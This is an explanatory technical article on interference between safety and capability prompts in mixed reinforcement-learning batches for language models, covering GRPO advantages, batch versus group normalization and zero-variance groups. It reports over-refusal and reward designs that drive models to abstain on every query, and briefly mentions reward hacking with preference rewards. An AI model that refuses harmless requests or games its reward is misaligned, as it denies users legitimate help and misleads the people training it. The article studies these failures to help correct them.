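# Interference between safety and capability prompts in a shared reinforcement learning batch

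## What does it mean for safety and capability prompts to share an RL batch?

Developers train a large language model in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text gives the model most of its knowledge, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

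Developers now use RL to teach models capability, safety and honesty. On a capability prompt, such as a mathematics problem, a programming exercise or an agent task (one that takes many steps with tools), the model earns reward for succeeding. On a safety prompt, it earns reward for handling a harmful or borderline request properly, and on an honesty prompt, for giving a true answer or admitting that it can't. Some developers teach these in separate runs. Others mix them, as NVIDIA did for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), whose main RL stage covered code, mathematics, agents, chat and safety together. In a mixed run, all the prompts in a batch contribute to the same weight update, so what the model learns from a few safety prompts may depend on the many capability prompts around them. Researchers call it interference when the capability prompts cause the model to learn less from the safety prompts,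 or to learn the wrong thing.

Most direct measurements of interference compare two capability tasks, such as mathematics and code, so it matters which prompts shared the batch in a given experiment. It also matters whether the training was RL or supervised.

### One step of training

Suppose a batch contains 90 mathematics problems and 10 safety prompts. Five of the safety prompts are plainly harmful requests, and the other five are harmless requests that look alarming. These numbers are invented but plausible. Reflection, the company behind the open-weight model Beam, kept safety tasks at 5% of the RL mixture for the "teacher" model that later passed its safety behaviour on to Beam, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

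The model first writes several responses, called rollouts, to each prompt, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. With eight rollouts per prompt, the batch holds 100 groups and 800 rollouts, 720 of them attempts at mathematics. A scoring procedure suited to the kind of prompt gives each rollout a numerical reward. The algorithm converts these rewards into advantages, which determine how strongly to reinforce or discourage each rollout. It then uses each advantage to compute a change to the weights, averages those changes over the batch, and takes one step before drawing the next batch.

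The rule behind that step is the policy gradient. Estimated from the $N$ rollouts in a batch, with the advantage defined as in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), it reads

$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}A(x_n,y_n)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_n\mid x_n),\qquad A(x,y)=R(x,y)-b(x).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a response, and the subscript $n$ numbers the rollouts. The model, which RL researchers call a policy, generates $y$ in reply to $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. $J$ is the model's average reward, and $\nabla_\theta J$ is the direction to move the weights to raise it fastest. The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction that makes the response more likely. It is multiplied by the advantage $A$, a number, so the update makes the response more likely when $A$ is positive and less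 likely when $A$ is negative. $R$ is the reward, and the baseline $b(x)$ is an estimate of the prompt's usual reward. Subtracting it from $R$ reduces the noise in the gradient without changing its expected value.

Algorithms differ mostly in where they get the baseline. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second large model to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the second model and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

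$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

$G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and std is the standard deviation. Some variants compute the mean or standard deviation over the whole batch instead. Suppose two of eight rollouts on a mathematics problem are right and earn 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group contributes no reward gradient.

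GRPO wraps these advantages in an objective with two brakes on it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) has a clean version, in which $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over prompts and their groups:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right].$$

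The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the current weights divided by its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the slightly older copy of the model that wrote it. The two probabilities differ because trainers often take several steps from one round of sampling. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sampled 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches of 512, so the weights had already changed by the last batch. Clipping limits how much one round of sampling can change the model. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the objective goes flat once a good rollout has become 20% more likely, or a bad one 20% less likely. The choice of $\varepsilon$ varies a lot in practice. The first RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 used an $\varepsilon$ of 10, which lets the ratio reach 11 before clipping takes effect.

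The KL penalty also limits how far training moves the model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. The reference is typically a frozen copy from before RL, unlike $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, which is updated throughout training. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.04 for DeepSeekMath and 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1, where it also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. Many recipes for reasoning models now omit the penalty, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

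The formula for the KL penalty gives only weak grounds for expecting it to protect refusals the model had already learned. The algorithm measures drift from the reference model on the rollouts in the batch, and in the example nine-tenths of those are attempts at math problems. A model could stay close to the reference on all the math rollouts and still change how it responds to requests it used to refuse.

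Setting the brakes aside, and giving every prompt equal weight, the whole step comes down to one line. Write $g_M$ for the average gradient over the 90 mathematics prompts and $g_S$ for the average over the 10 safety prompts. The weights move along

$$g=0.9\,g_M+0.1\,g_S.$$

### What each kind of prompt rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks a math answer against the known one or runs submitted code against test cases. Chat has no answer key, so developers train a preference model on pairs of responses, using judgments from people or another model about which response is better (66,000 pairs for DeepSeek-R1). In the standard version, the probability that response $y_c$ beats $y_r$ depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. A preference score of 3 therefore means little by itself and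 has no fixed relation to the 0 or 1 from an answer checker.

Training on safety prompts requires a way to judge harm. DeepSeek trained a classifier on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. But if the reward measures only safety, a model can get full marks by refusing every request. To discourage over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests, the reward must also depend on whether the request is harmful. Reflection's judge for Beam classifies each response as answered, refused or pivoted (steered towards something safe). Answering passes on a harmless request and fails on a harmful one, while refusing and pivoting do the reverse. NVIDIA applied the same principle to the preference data for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), where the rejected response is the unsafe one for a harmful prompt and a refusal for a safe prompt.

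Refusals get opposite advantages on harmful and harmless requests. Say six of eight rollouts refuse. If the request was harmful, each refusal gets +0.58 and each compliant answer gets −1.73. If it was harmless, each refusal gets −0.58 and each compliant answer gets +1.73. The model has to tell the two kinds of request apart, and they can look much alike. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), whose work includes supervised fine-tuning, points out that "inject", "drop" and "execute" signal danger in safety data but are ordinary vocabulary in SQL, the database language. Because the same weights handle both uses, training that makes refusal more likely after one can make it more likely after the other. Some requests also have both a harmful and a benign reading. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that as safety training makes a model more resistant to jailbreaks,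 the model usually becomes less helpful on harmless prompts.

The mix within the safety prompts matters too. The running example splits them evenly between harmful and harmless, but in Beam's safety data, harmful tasks outnumbered harmless ones five to one. A model can learn to over-refuse from a lopsided safety set even without any math prompts in training.

Training on honesty prompts depends on how the reward scores "I don't know". The standard reward for short factual questions is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so admitting ignorance scores the same as fabricating an answer. *TruthRL* (2025) instead gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a false answer. In a group of two rollouts, one abstaining and one wrong, the standard reward gives both 0 and provides no training signal, while *TruthRL*'s reward favours the abstention. *Train for Truth, Keep the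 Skills* (2025) gives an expression of uncertainty the full reward of 1.

In a mixed batch, the scoring depends on the prompt. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports GRPO runs on mixed safety and general prompts in which a single judge model uses a five-point scale to score safety prompts on safety and helpfulness, and general prompts on task performance alone. A general-task rollout therefore earns no reward for safety. For refusal to survive the training step, either the safety prompts must reinforce it or the general prompts must happen not to disturb it.

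### Three things that "interference" can mean

One complaint is that safety prompts supply too little signal. In the example their weight is only 0.1, and groups with identical rewards reduce it further because they carry no reward gradient. Suppose the model already handles eight of the ten safety prompts correctly in every rollout, while half of the mathematics groups contain a mix of right and wrong answers. Then 47 groups carry a reward gradient, and two of them are about safety. Safety prompts still make up 10% of the batch, but only about 4% of the groups that affect training through reward. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that tasks differ widely in how often their prompts yield no gradient, though it studied RL on reasoning tasks with no safety prompts in the batch. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA describes a simpler form of the shortage, in which adding training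 environments dilutes each domain's signal by leaving it fewer samples in any given batch. Reflection tried to make good use of its 5% by dropping tasks that the supervised model already handled reliably.

Even when both kinds of prompt provide enough signal, their gradients $g_M$ and $g_S$ can differ in length. If the mathematics gradient were five times as long as the safety gradient, mathematics would outweigh safety 45 to 1 in the step, and counting prompts or informative groups would not reveal the imbalance. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, found that some tasks produce much larger gradients than others in RL, and that the larger gradients did not bring larger gains in performance. Safety gradients could also be long enough to outweigh the mathematics gradients.

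Then there are updates that oppose each other. Let $J_S$ be the expected reward on safety prompts. After a small step of size $\alpha$ along $g$, it changes by roughly

$$\Delta J_S\approx\alpha\left(0.1\,\lVert g_S\rVert^2+0.9\,g_M\cdot g_S\right).$$

The first term is the safety prompts' own contribution, and it is never negative. The second is the contribution of the mathematics prompts, and its sign is that of the inner product $g_M\cdot g_S$, which *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) calls gradient interference. A positive inner product means that mathematics training also improves safety, while a negative one is a gradient conflict, in which a step on mathematics alone would make safety worse. In the mixed step, conflict only slows the improvement in safety until $g_M\cdot g_S$ falls below $-\lVert g_S\rVert^2/9$, at which point safety gets worse. In a batch split evenly between mathematics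 and safety, the threshold would be $-\lVert g_S\rVert^2$, nine times as far from zero. A shortage of safety prompts therefore allows a much weaker conflict to make safety worse, and the shortage and the conflict are hard to distinguish in practice.

The approximation assumes a small, plain gradient step, but common optimizers rescale the gradient weight by weight. It also covers only one step at a time, so the inner product can miss conflict that appears across steps. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, found such conflict when they trained models with GRPO on a mixture of mathematics, code, chat and instruction following, again without safety prompts. Two domains' gradients at the same point may be nearly perpendicular, yet one update lowers the probability of certain tokens and the next raises it again.

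### When the reward itself is wrong

All three kinds of interference happen to safety prompts because of the other prompts in the batch, but a badly set reward can do damage even when the batch contains only one kind of prompt. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on grade-school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability $p$ when it answers, answering earns $p-\lambda(1-p)$ on average, which is more than the 0 for abstaining only when $\lambda<p/(1-p)$. With $p=0.701$, the threshold is 2.34. With the penalty at a quarter of this threshold, the trained models abstained on 1% and 3% of held-out problems. At four times the threshold, both runs abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that the original model had solved eight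 times out of eight. Anyone who saw this behaviour after a mixed run might well blame the mixture, but this batch contained only mathematics problems.

The three-level reward of 1, 0 and −1 can fail in the same way. *KARL* (2026) reports that models trained with it on factual questions often end up abstaining on every query, while in *TruthRL* the same values kept abstention at a moderate level. The difference may come from how hard the questions are, though neither paper tests this. By the threshold formula, a penalty of 1 favours answering only when the model is right more than half the time, so harder questions would lead to more abstention. Once the model abstains on everything, all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward and learning stops, which looks like a shortage of signal even though the reward caused it.

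Learned rewards can cause a related problem, reward hacking, in which a model finds responses that score well without being good. DeepSeek found that training longer with preference-based rewards could lead to reward hacking, so it used these rewards and general prompts only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of DeepSeek-R1's second RL stage. In all these cases, one can check whether the other prompts are responsible by training on the affected prompts alone, with the same reward. If the failure persists, the other prompts did not cause it.

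A mathematics reward that gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer is harder to classify. In *TruthRL*, a two-level reward quickly pushed abstention to nearly zero. A developer who wants the model to admit when it can't solve those problems has chosen the wrong reward. Another developer may want only accuracy on the mathematics prompts and teach honesty through separate prompts in the same batch. Each reward then suits its own prompts, but the habit of always answering spreads from the mathematics prompts to the honesty prompts through the shared weights, so the loss of honesty is interference in the full sense.

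## How does normalizing rewards tie one prompt's update to the rest of the batch?

Prompts that share a batch can affect one another before the algorithm computes any gradient. Some algorithms normalize a reward by subtracting a centre or dividing by a scale that they compute from the whole batch instead of the prompt's own group. A safety rollout's advantage then depends partly on how well the model did on mathematics prompts in the same batch.

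### Four ways to compute an advantage

Let $r$ be the reward of one rollout, $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards in the batch. Let $s_B$ be the standard deviation over the batch of the centred rewards $r-\mu_g$. It is usually smaller than $\sigma_B$, because subtracting each group's mean removes the differences in average reward between prompts.

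| Scheme | Advantage | Numbers taken from other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | $r-\mu_g$ | none |
| Group normalization | $(r-\mu_g)/\sigma_g$ | none |
| Group centring, batch scaling | $(r-\mu_g)/s_B$ | the scale $s_B$ |
| Full batch normalization | $(r-\mu_B)/\sigma_B$ | the centre $\mu_B$ and the scale $\sigma_B$ |

Standard GRPO uses group normalization, and the Dr. GRPO variant drops the scaling. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of RL techniques for reasoning models, gives the formula for full batch normalization. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends that scheme for training with a single rollout per prompt, where there is no group to average over. For several rollouts per prompt, a second version of the algorithm subtracts the group mean and then scales by the batch. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning models, describes the same combination,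 and *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses it because its groups vary in size. All three methods also subtract the batch mean of the centred rewards, but this has no effect when the batch holds whole groups, because the centred rewards in each group already sum to zero.

### A shared centre adds noise

The batch mean acts as a baseline, and a baseline $b$ leaves the expected gradient alone provided it doesn't depend on the response:

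$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The probabilities of all responses add up to one, so nothing can make every response more likely at once, and on average the extra pushes cancel. The batch mean nearly meets the condition. It does include the rollout's own reward, but only as one of 800 in the running example, which shrinks the expected gradient by 1/800. (The mean of a group of eight shrinks it by an eighth, for all prompts alike.)

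A shared centre does add noise, and most of it affects the minority prompt type. Suppose 90% of a batch's rollouts are mathematics and 10% are safety, every reward is 0 or 1, and the model succeeds on 40% of the mathematics rollouts and 90% of the safety rollouts. The batch mean is $0.9\times0.4+0.1\times0.9=0.45$ and the standard deviation is 0.50. Full batch normalization then gives every success an advantage of +1.11 and every failure −0.90, whatever the prompt. The average advantage is about +0.9 for safety and −0.1 for mathematics, whereas group centring would have made both averages zero. The +0.9 reflects only that mathematics was harder than safety in this batch, so it doesn't help distinguish a good safety response from a bad one.

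Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, worked out how much noise this adds. They studied systems in which several AI agents, such as a solver and a verifier, share one mean and standard deviation. If agent $k$'s rewards have mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$, and the shared figures are $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, the agent's mean squared gradient is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2},$$

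apart from a correction that they found was often small. Putting safety and mathematics in place of the agents gives 1.18 for safety, of which 0.82 comes from the gap between the means. For mathematics the total is 0.98, and the gap contributes 0.01. With nine-tenths of the rollouts, mathematics largely sets the mean, so it pays almost nothing for being measured against it.

Feng and colleagues ran RL on mathematics and web-search tasks, with no safety prompts. Giving each agent its own mean and standard deviation removed most of the spikes in gradient size. When the agents shared one model's weights, the arrangement closest to a mixed batch, average accuracy rose by 1 to 4.5 points. The largest gain, from 28.0% to 43.8%, came in a system whose agents had separate weights and had learned to stop searching. Because the mean and standard deviation were changed together, the results don't show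 how much each contributed.

With pass/fail rewards, subtracting a shared mean still gives passes a positive advantage and failures a negative one, because the mean lies between 0 and 1. With graded rewards, the sign can be wrong. Suppose a safety judge gives scores that average 0.9 and vary by 0.05 within each group. A response that scores 0.85 is below average for its prompt but far above the batch mean of 0.45, so its advantage is about +0.82 and the update makes it more likely. Subtracting its own group's mean would have given −0.10 on the same scale. A response that scores 0.95 gets +1.02, so over many samples the policy still shifts toward better responses. In a single group of eight, though, the update depends much more on which responses the model happened to sample than on how they scored.

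Conversely, a mathematics attempt with partial credit of 0.42 can get a negative advantage even though it is better than average for its prompt. Wang, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Outcome-Balanced PPO and Policy-Induced Flow Rectification for Flow-Based VLA Policies*, point out this kind of sign flip in RL for robots that learn many tasks at once. They avoid it by rescaling positive and negative advantages separately.

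The cancellation above also assumes a plain policy gradient, and it can fail when the objective is clipped. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu et al., 2026) gives an example in which a good action has a true advantage of +2 and a bad one has −5. If the baseline is 10 too low, the algorithm uses +12 and +5 instead, and clipping limits how far the bad action's probability can rise rather than how far it can fall. The error in that example comes from comparing later turns of a task with its start, but a badly placed batch mean has the same effect. The paper concludes that the update makes the bad action more likely. That seems too strong, because the argument treats each action separately, while the two probabilities must add up to one. On average, the good action's larger advantage still pushes the bad one down, but the push can end too early. If the good action starts at 10% and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the clipped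 objective with the shifted advantages is highest when the bad action has fallen from 90% to 88%. With the true advantages, it is highest when the bad action has fallen to 72%.

### A shared scale leaves the imbalance in place

Now keep the group's own centre and share only the scale. The safety scores again vary by 0.05 within a group, while mathematics rewards of 0 or 1 at 40% success vary by 0.49. The batch scale is

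$$s_B=\sqrt{0.9\times0.49^2+0.1\times0.05^2}\approx0.465.$$

A typical safety advantage is therefore $0.05/0.465\approx0.11$, and a typical mathematics advantage is $0.49/0.465\approx1.05$. There are nine mathematics prompts for each safety prompt, so the total advantage for mathematics is about 88 times the total for safety. Group normalization would make the typical advantage 1 for both kinds of prompt and return the ratio to 9 to 1.

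Leaving the rewards unscaled also gives 88 to 1, since dividing every advantage by the same number can't change a ratio. So batch scaling doesn't cause the imbalance, but it doesn't correct it either. (Gradient lengths can still differ for other reasons, so this is not yet a ratio of gradients.)

The size of this imbalance depends on the safety reward. A pass/fail judge like the one Reflection used for Beam gives a spread of 0.30 when 90% of responses pass, and mathematics then has about 15 times as much total advantage as safety. If the reward came from a preference model whose scores had a spread of 3 within a group, safety would have two-thirds as much total advantage as mathematics, with a ninth as many prompts.

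In *GoLongRL*, Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on real rewards, although all nine of their tasks were capability tasks. The model answered questions about long documents, ranked items or wrote summaries, and each task had its own metric as the reward. They computed the average absolute advantage for each task, then measured how much it varied between tasks as a fraction of the overall average. The variation was 0.54 without scaling, 0.34 with group normalization, and 0.18 when they divided by a scale computed separately for each task.

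Group normalization probably fell short there because it sets each group's root-mean-square advantage to 1, whereas this measure depends on the average absolute advantage. For pass/fail rewards with success rate $p$, that average is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 1 when half the rollouts succeed, 0.66 when one in eight does, and zero when none do.

### What group normalization costs

Dividing by $\sigma_g$ puts prompts on an equal footing, but it also removes information about how much the rewards differ. Suppose all eight responses to a harmful request are good refusals, and the judge's scores differ by 0.01 for no real reason. Group normalization turns these accidental differences into advantages as large as those between right and wrong answers to a mathematics problem. An answer checker rarely produces such small differences, but a model that grades on a fine scale easily could.

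When the rewards in a group are nearly equal, dividing by their standard deviation can magnify the differences between them without limit, so the danger is that the model trains on noise as strongly as on real differences. The advantages themselves stay bounded, because no member of a group of $G$ can be more than $\sqrt{G-1}$ standard deviations from the mean. With eight rollouts, no advantage exceeds 2.65 in size, so Hu, Liu and colleagues are not quite right that the advantage explodes.

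Group normalization also gives large advantages to rare outcomes. In a group with success rate $p$, each success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ (Cheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization*). One success in eight gets +2.65, while the seven failures get −0.38 each. The paper reports that in the first rollouts of a mixed RL run on capability tasks, physics problems, with 48% accuracy, had a nearly symmetric spread of advantages. Instruction-following prompts, with 16% accuracy, mostly had small negative advantages and a few very large positive ones.

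On safety prompts, the rare outcome is more often a failure. If one response out of eight complies with a harmful request, its normalized reward is −2.65, which a developer may want. But if the judge wrongly marks one good refusal as unsafe, that refusal also gets −2.65.

Dividing by $\sigma_g$ also changes the objective. With pass/fail rewards and large groups, each prompt contributes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ to the objective instead of its success rate $p$. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest near 0 and 1, so going from 98% to 99% counts about four times as much as going from 50% to 51%. In the example with safety at 90% and mathematics at 40%, a small gain in the success rate on a safety prompt counts 1.6 times as much as the same gain on a mathematics prompt. This weighting favours safety here, but only as a side effect of the normalization.

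### The case for batch statistics

Hu, Liu and colleagues make three arguments against computing the scale from a small group. The first is the instability just discussed. The second is that the model learns to beat its other attempts at the same prompt and may overfit to the prompts it trains on. The third is that, with few rollouts, the standard deviation depends noticeably on the reward it is supposed to scale.

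Their proof of the statistical point starts from rewards of the form $r_i=\theta+\epsilon_i$, where $\theta$ is the true average for the prompt (here not the weights) and the $\epsilon_i$ are independent normal errors with the same variance. For a group of $N$ they show that

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i\mid\epsilon_i]=\left(1-\tfrac1N\right)\epsilon_i\,g(\epsilon_i),$$

where $g(\epsilon_i)$ is the expected value of one over the group's standard deviation. An unusually large error also increases the standard deviation, so $g$ is not constant and the advantage is not proportional to $\epsilon_i$. As $N$ grows, the standard deviation settles to a constant and the distortion disappears. Hu, Liu and colleagues therefore prefer to compute it from a batch of 1,024 or so rollouts instead of a group of four or eight.

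The proof assumes that all the rewards share one mean and one variance. That holds for eight rollouts of the same prompt, but not for a batch that mixes mathematics and safety prompts. A larger batch doesn't fix this. Its standard deviation settles to a constant, but in the example above that constant is 0.465, which is close to the standard deviation for mathematics and nine times the one for safety. The proof shows that small groups give a noisy scale, not that a batch gives the right scale for each kind of prompt.

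Their experiments don't test this either, since each run used one kind of reward. In one experiment, they trained on only 30 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. GRPO reached 95% on those problems and 0% on the next year's exam, while full batch normalization reached 71% and 2.5%. With 16 attempts per problem, GRPO reached 0.4% on the new exam and full batch normalization reached 40%. On logic puzzles, the average score was 62.1 with batch statistics and 55.7 with GRPO. Group centring with batch scaling averaged 24.1% on mathematics with a Python tool, against 22.6% for GRPO. On chat, scored by a preference model, the two approaches scored about the same, at 46.7 and 46.8. These results are decent evidence that batch statistics can help the model generalize within a domain.

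Hu, Fu and colleagues defend batch scaling on different grounds. They argue that once the algorithm has drawn a batch, $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ are constants, and that subtracting one constant and dividing by another can't change which policy is best for that step. They are right about division when the clipped objective is used alone, because dividing all the advantages by a positive number scales the whole objective. But with a separate KL penalty, dividing the advantages by 0.465 makes the reward count about twice as much relative to the penalty, so it can change which policy is best.

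The part about subtraction contradicts their example about clipping, where shifting all the advantages changed where the update stopped. Subtracting $\mu_B$ does little harm in their algorithm, because they have already centred the rewards within each group, which makes $\mu_B$ close to zero. The argument doesn't apply to full batch normalization, where $\mu_B$ was 0.45.

More importantly, scaling all advantages by a common constant leaves the best policy for the unscaled rewards unchanged, but it also preserves their imbalance, in which mathematics already had 88 times the total advantage of safety. Hu, Fu and colleagues object to group normalization because it divides each prompt's advantages by a different number, which breaks their guarantee that every update improves the model. But if the model could choose its responses to each prompt separately, a different positive constant for each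 prompt wouldn't change the best choice either. The constants matter because the prompts share the same weights, so improving the responses to one can worsen the responses to another. Whether it's a mistake to change the balance between prompts depends on whether the original reward scales were meaningful. The judge's scores happen to vary by 0.05, and probably nobody chose that spread to reflect how much safety should count.

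### Comparisons in training

Hu, Fu and colleagues compared three schemes by training the open-weight model Qwen3-14B with their own algorithm on AppWorld and BFCL, two benchmarks in which an agent completes tasks by calling software tools. The average success rate was 47.1% with no scaling, 60.3% with group normalization and 60.8% with group centring and batch scaling. Scaling helped a lot, mostly on AppWorld, but it made little difference whether the scale came from the group or the batch. They argue that leaving out the batch scale should not move the optimum, but evidently it can still greatly change how a finite training run goes.

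Mistral ran a similar comparison while developing Magistral and found no significant difference between minibatch normalization, group normalization and no normalization, either in benchmark scores or in how the length of responses grew. It chose minibatch normalization for its later experiments. (A minibatch is the part of a sampled batch used for one step, so it is what the rest of this discussion calls a batch.)

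For *Magistral*, Mistral trained only on problems with checkable solutions, about 38,000 in mathematics and 35,000 in programming. It used no safety prompts, so this result doesn't show that normalization is unimportant when safety prompts share the batch. Both kinds of problem earned rewards on the same scale, with 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.9 more for a correct solution, and small adjustments for length and language. Mistral also removed mathematics problems that were too easy or too hard, and dropped groups of responses that all earned the same reward.

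Under those conditions, the schemes can differ only slightly. With pass/fail rewards and eight rollouts, the standard deviation of any group with mixed results is between 0.33 and 0.50, so group normalization can change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of 1.5 at most. In the safety example, the factor was almost 10. A conclusive comparison would need rewards with very different spreads in the same batch.

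### Scaling each kind of prompt separately

A compromise is to take the statistics from all the prompts of one kind. *AgentRL* (2025) does this for RL on several agent tasks at once, normalizing the advantages within each task to a mean of zero and a variance of one. In the running example, this returns mathematics and safety to 9 to 1. Unlike group normalization, it still gives a safety prompt with large differences in reward larger advantages than one with tiny differences. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this approach equalizes scale without accounting for how far along the model is on each task or how much it is still exploring.

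The result also depends on which prompts count as one task. Suppose a developer treats all safety prompts as one task. Half are harmful requests, whose scores vary by 0.05 within a group, and half are harmless requests, whose scores vary by 0.30. The shared scale is then about 0.215. Typical advantages are 0.23 on the harmful requests and 1.4 on the harmless ones, so the push toward answering harmless requests is about six times as strong as the push toward refusing harmful ones.

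## When do safety prompts stop contributing to the update?

Rescaling can't help a zero-variance group, because its advantages are zero at any scale. Such groups occur more often on prompts where the model behaves consistently.

### The chance of a mixed group

Suppose a judge marks each response safe or unsafe, and the model responds safely to a given prompt with probability $p$. It samples $G$ rollouts independently, so they are all safe with probability $p^G$ and all unsafe with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance that the group contains both kinds is therefore

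$$P_{\text{mix}}=1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the chance of a group containing both safe and unsafe responses approaches zero as $p$, the probability of a safe response, approaches 0 or 1. A prompt that the model answers safely 99% of the time produces mixed groups as rarely as one it answers safely 1% of the time.

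GRPO compares the responses to a prompt only with one another, so all eight get an advantage of zero when they earn the same reward. This doesn't matter if all eight refuse a harmful request, because there is nothing to correct. It is a problem if all eight comply, because the model still needs to learn to refuse. A model that always refuses a harmless request or never says "I don't know" is stuck in the same way, since RL can't reinforce a response that the model never samples.

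(Full batch normalization is an exception. In the earlier example it gave every failure −0.90, so a wholly unsafe group would still produce an update. That update makes all eight responses less likely without indicating what the model should write instead.)

Take the batch of 90 mathematics prompts and 10 safety prompts again, with $G=8$. If the model solves each mathematics problem half the time, 99.2% of the mathematics groups are mixed. If it responds safely 99% of the time, only 7.7% of the safety groups are. The safety share of the informative groups is then

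$$\frac{0.1\times0.077}{0.1\times0.077+0.9\times0.992}\approx0.9\%.$$

The batch contains less than one informative safety group on average, and about 45% of batches contain none. Doubling the group size to 16 requires twice as many samples but raises the fraction of safety groups with mixed rewards to only 15%.

If $p$ falls to 0.9, 57% of the safety groups are mixed and the safety share rises to about 6%. These figures assume that every safety prompt has the same $p$. A model that is always safe on nine prompts and never safe on the tenth is also safe 90% of the time, but none of its groups are mixed. For a given average, differences between prompts can only reduce the number of informative groups.

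### Does the returning signal correct the drift?

The rise from 0.9% to 6% suggests that the problem might correct itself. If mathematics training makes refusals less reliable, mixed safety groups reappear and push the model back toward safe responses. To get a rough estimate of this push, suppose training can change only the log-odds of a safe response, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Under group normalization, the average push from one group then equals the expected standard deviation of its rewards. With eight rollouts, that is 0.026 at $p=0.99$, 0.21 at $p=0.9$ and 0.46 at $p=0.5$.

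When the probability of a safe response falls below one half, the safety prompts' push towards safe responses weakens again. If mathematics training lowers the log-odds of a safe response at a slow, steady rate, safety declines until the two pushes balance, possibly at a level the developer would not accept. If that rate exceeds the strongest push the safety prompts can supply, the two never balance, and the model moves towards giving only unsafe responses, where the safety prompts no longer provide a training signal.

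The closest measurements come from reasoning tasks. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with GRPO and returned to problems on which all its responses had once been correct. In 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%), the new group contained both correct and incorrect responses. Random sampling could produce this result without any forgetting. A model that solves a problem 97% of the time gets all eight attempts right in 78% of groups, so 22% of such problems would seem to regress on the next visit even if the weights stayed the same.

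A controlled comparison by Qin and colleagues is better evidence. Starting from one checkpoint, they reviewed the same problems either at once or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further performance on the late-reviewed problems lagged behind. After a 20-step delay, performance on them improved once they returned to the batch. Training on a prompt again therefore repairs some of the damage, but in a single pass through the data no prompt comes up again. Refusal is probably less fragile than the solution to one problem, because a safety prompt in the current batch can correct drift that also affects earlier safety prompts. This may not happen for a rare type of jailbreak with only a few training prompts.

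Qin and colleagues then used about 2% of training prompts for scheduled reviews. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 60.3% to 64.1%. Of the problems that had passed review by step 200, 11.5% still failed a later, stricter test of 16 attempts, compared with 15.3% of the same problems under plain GRPO.

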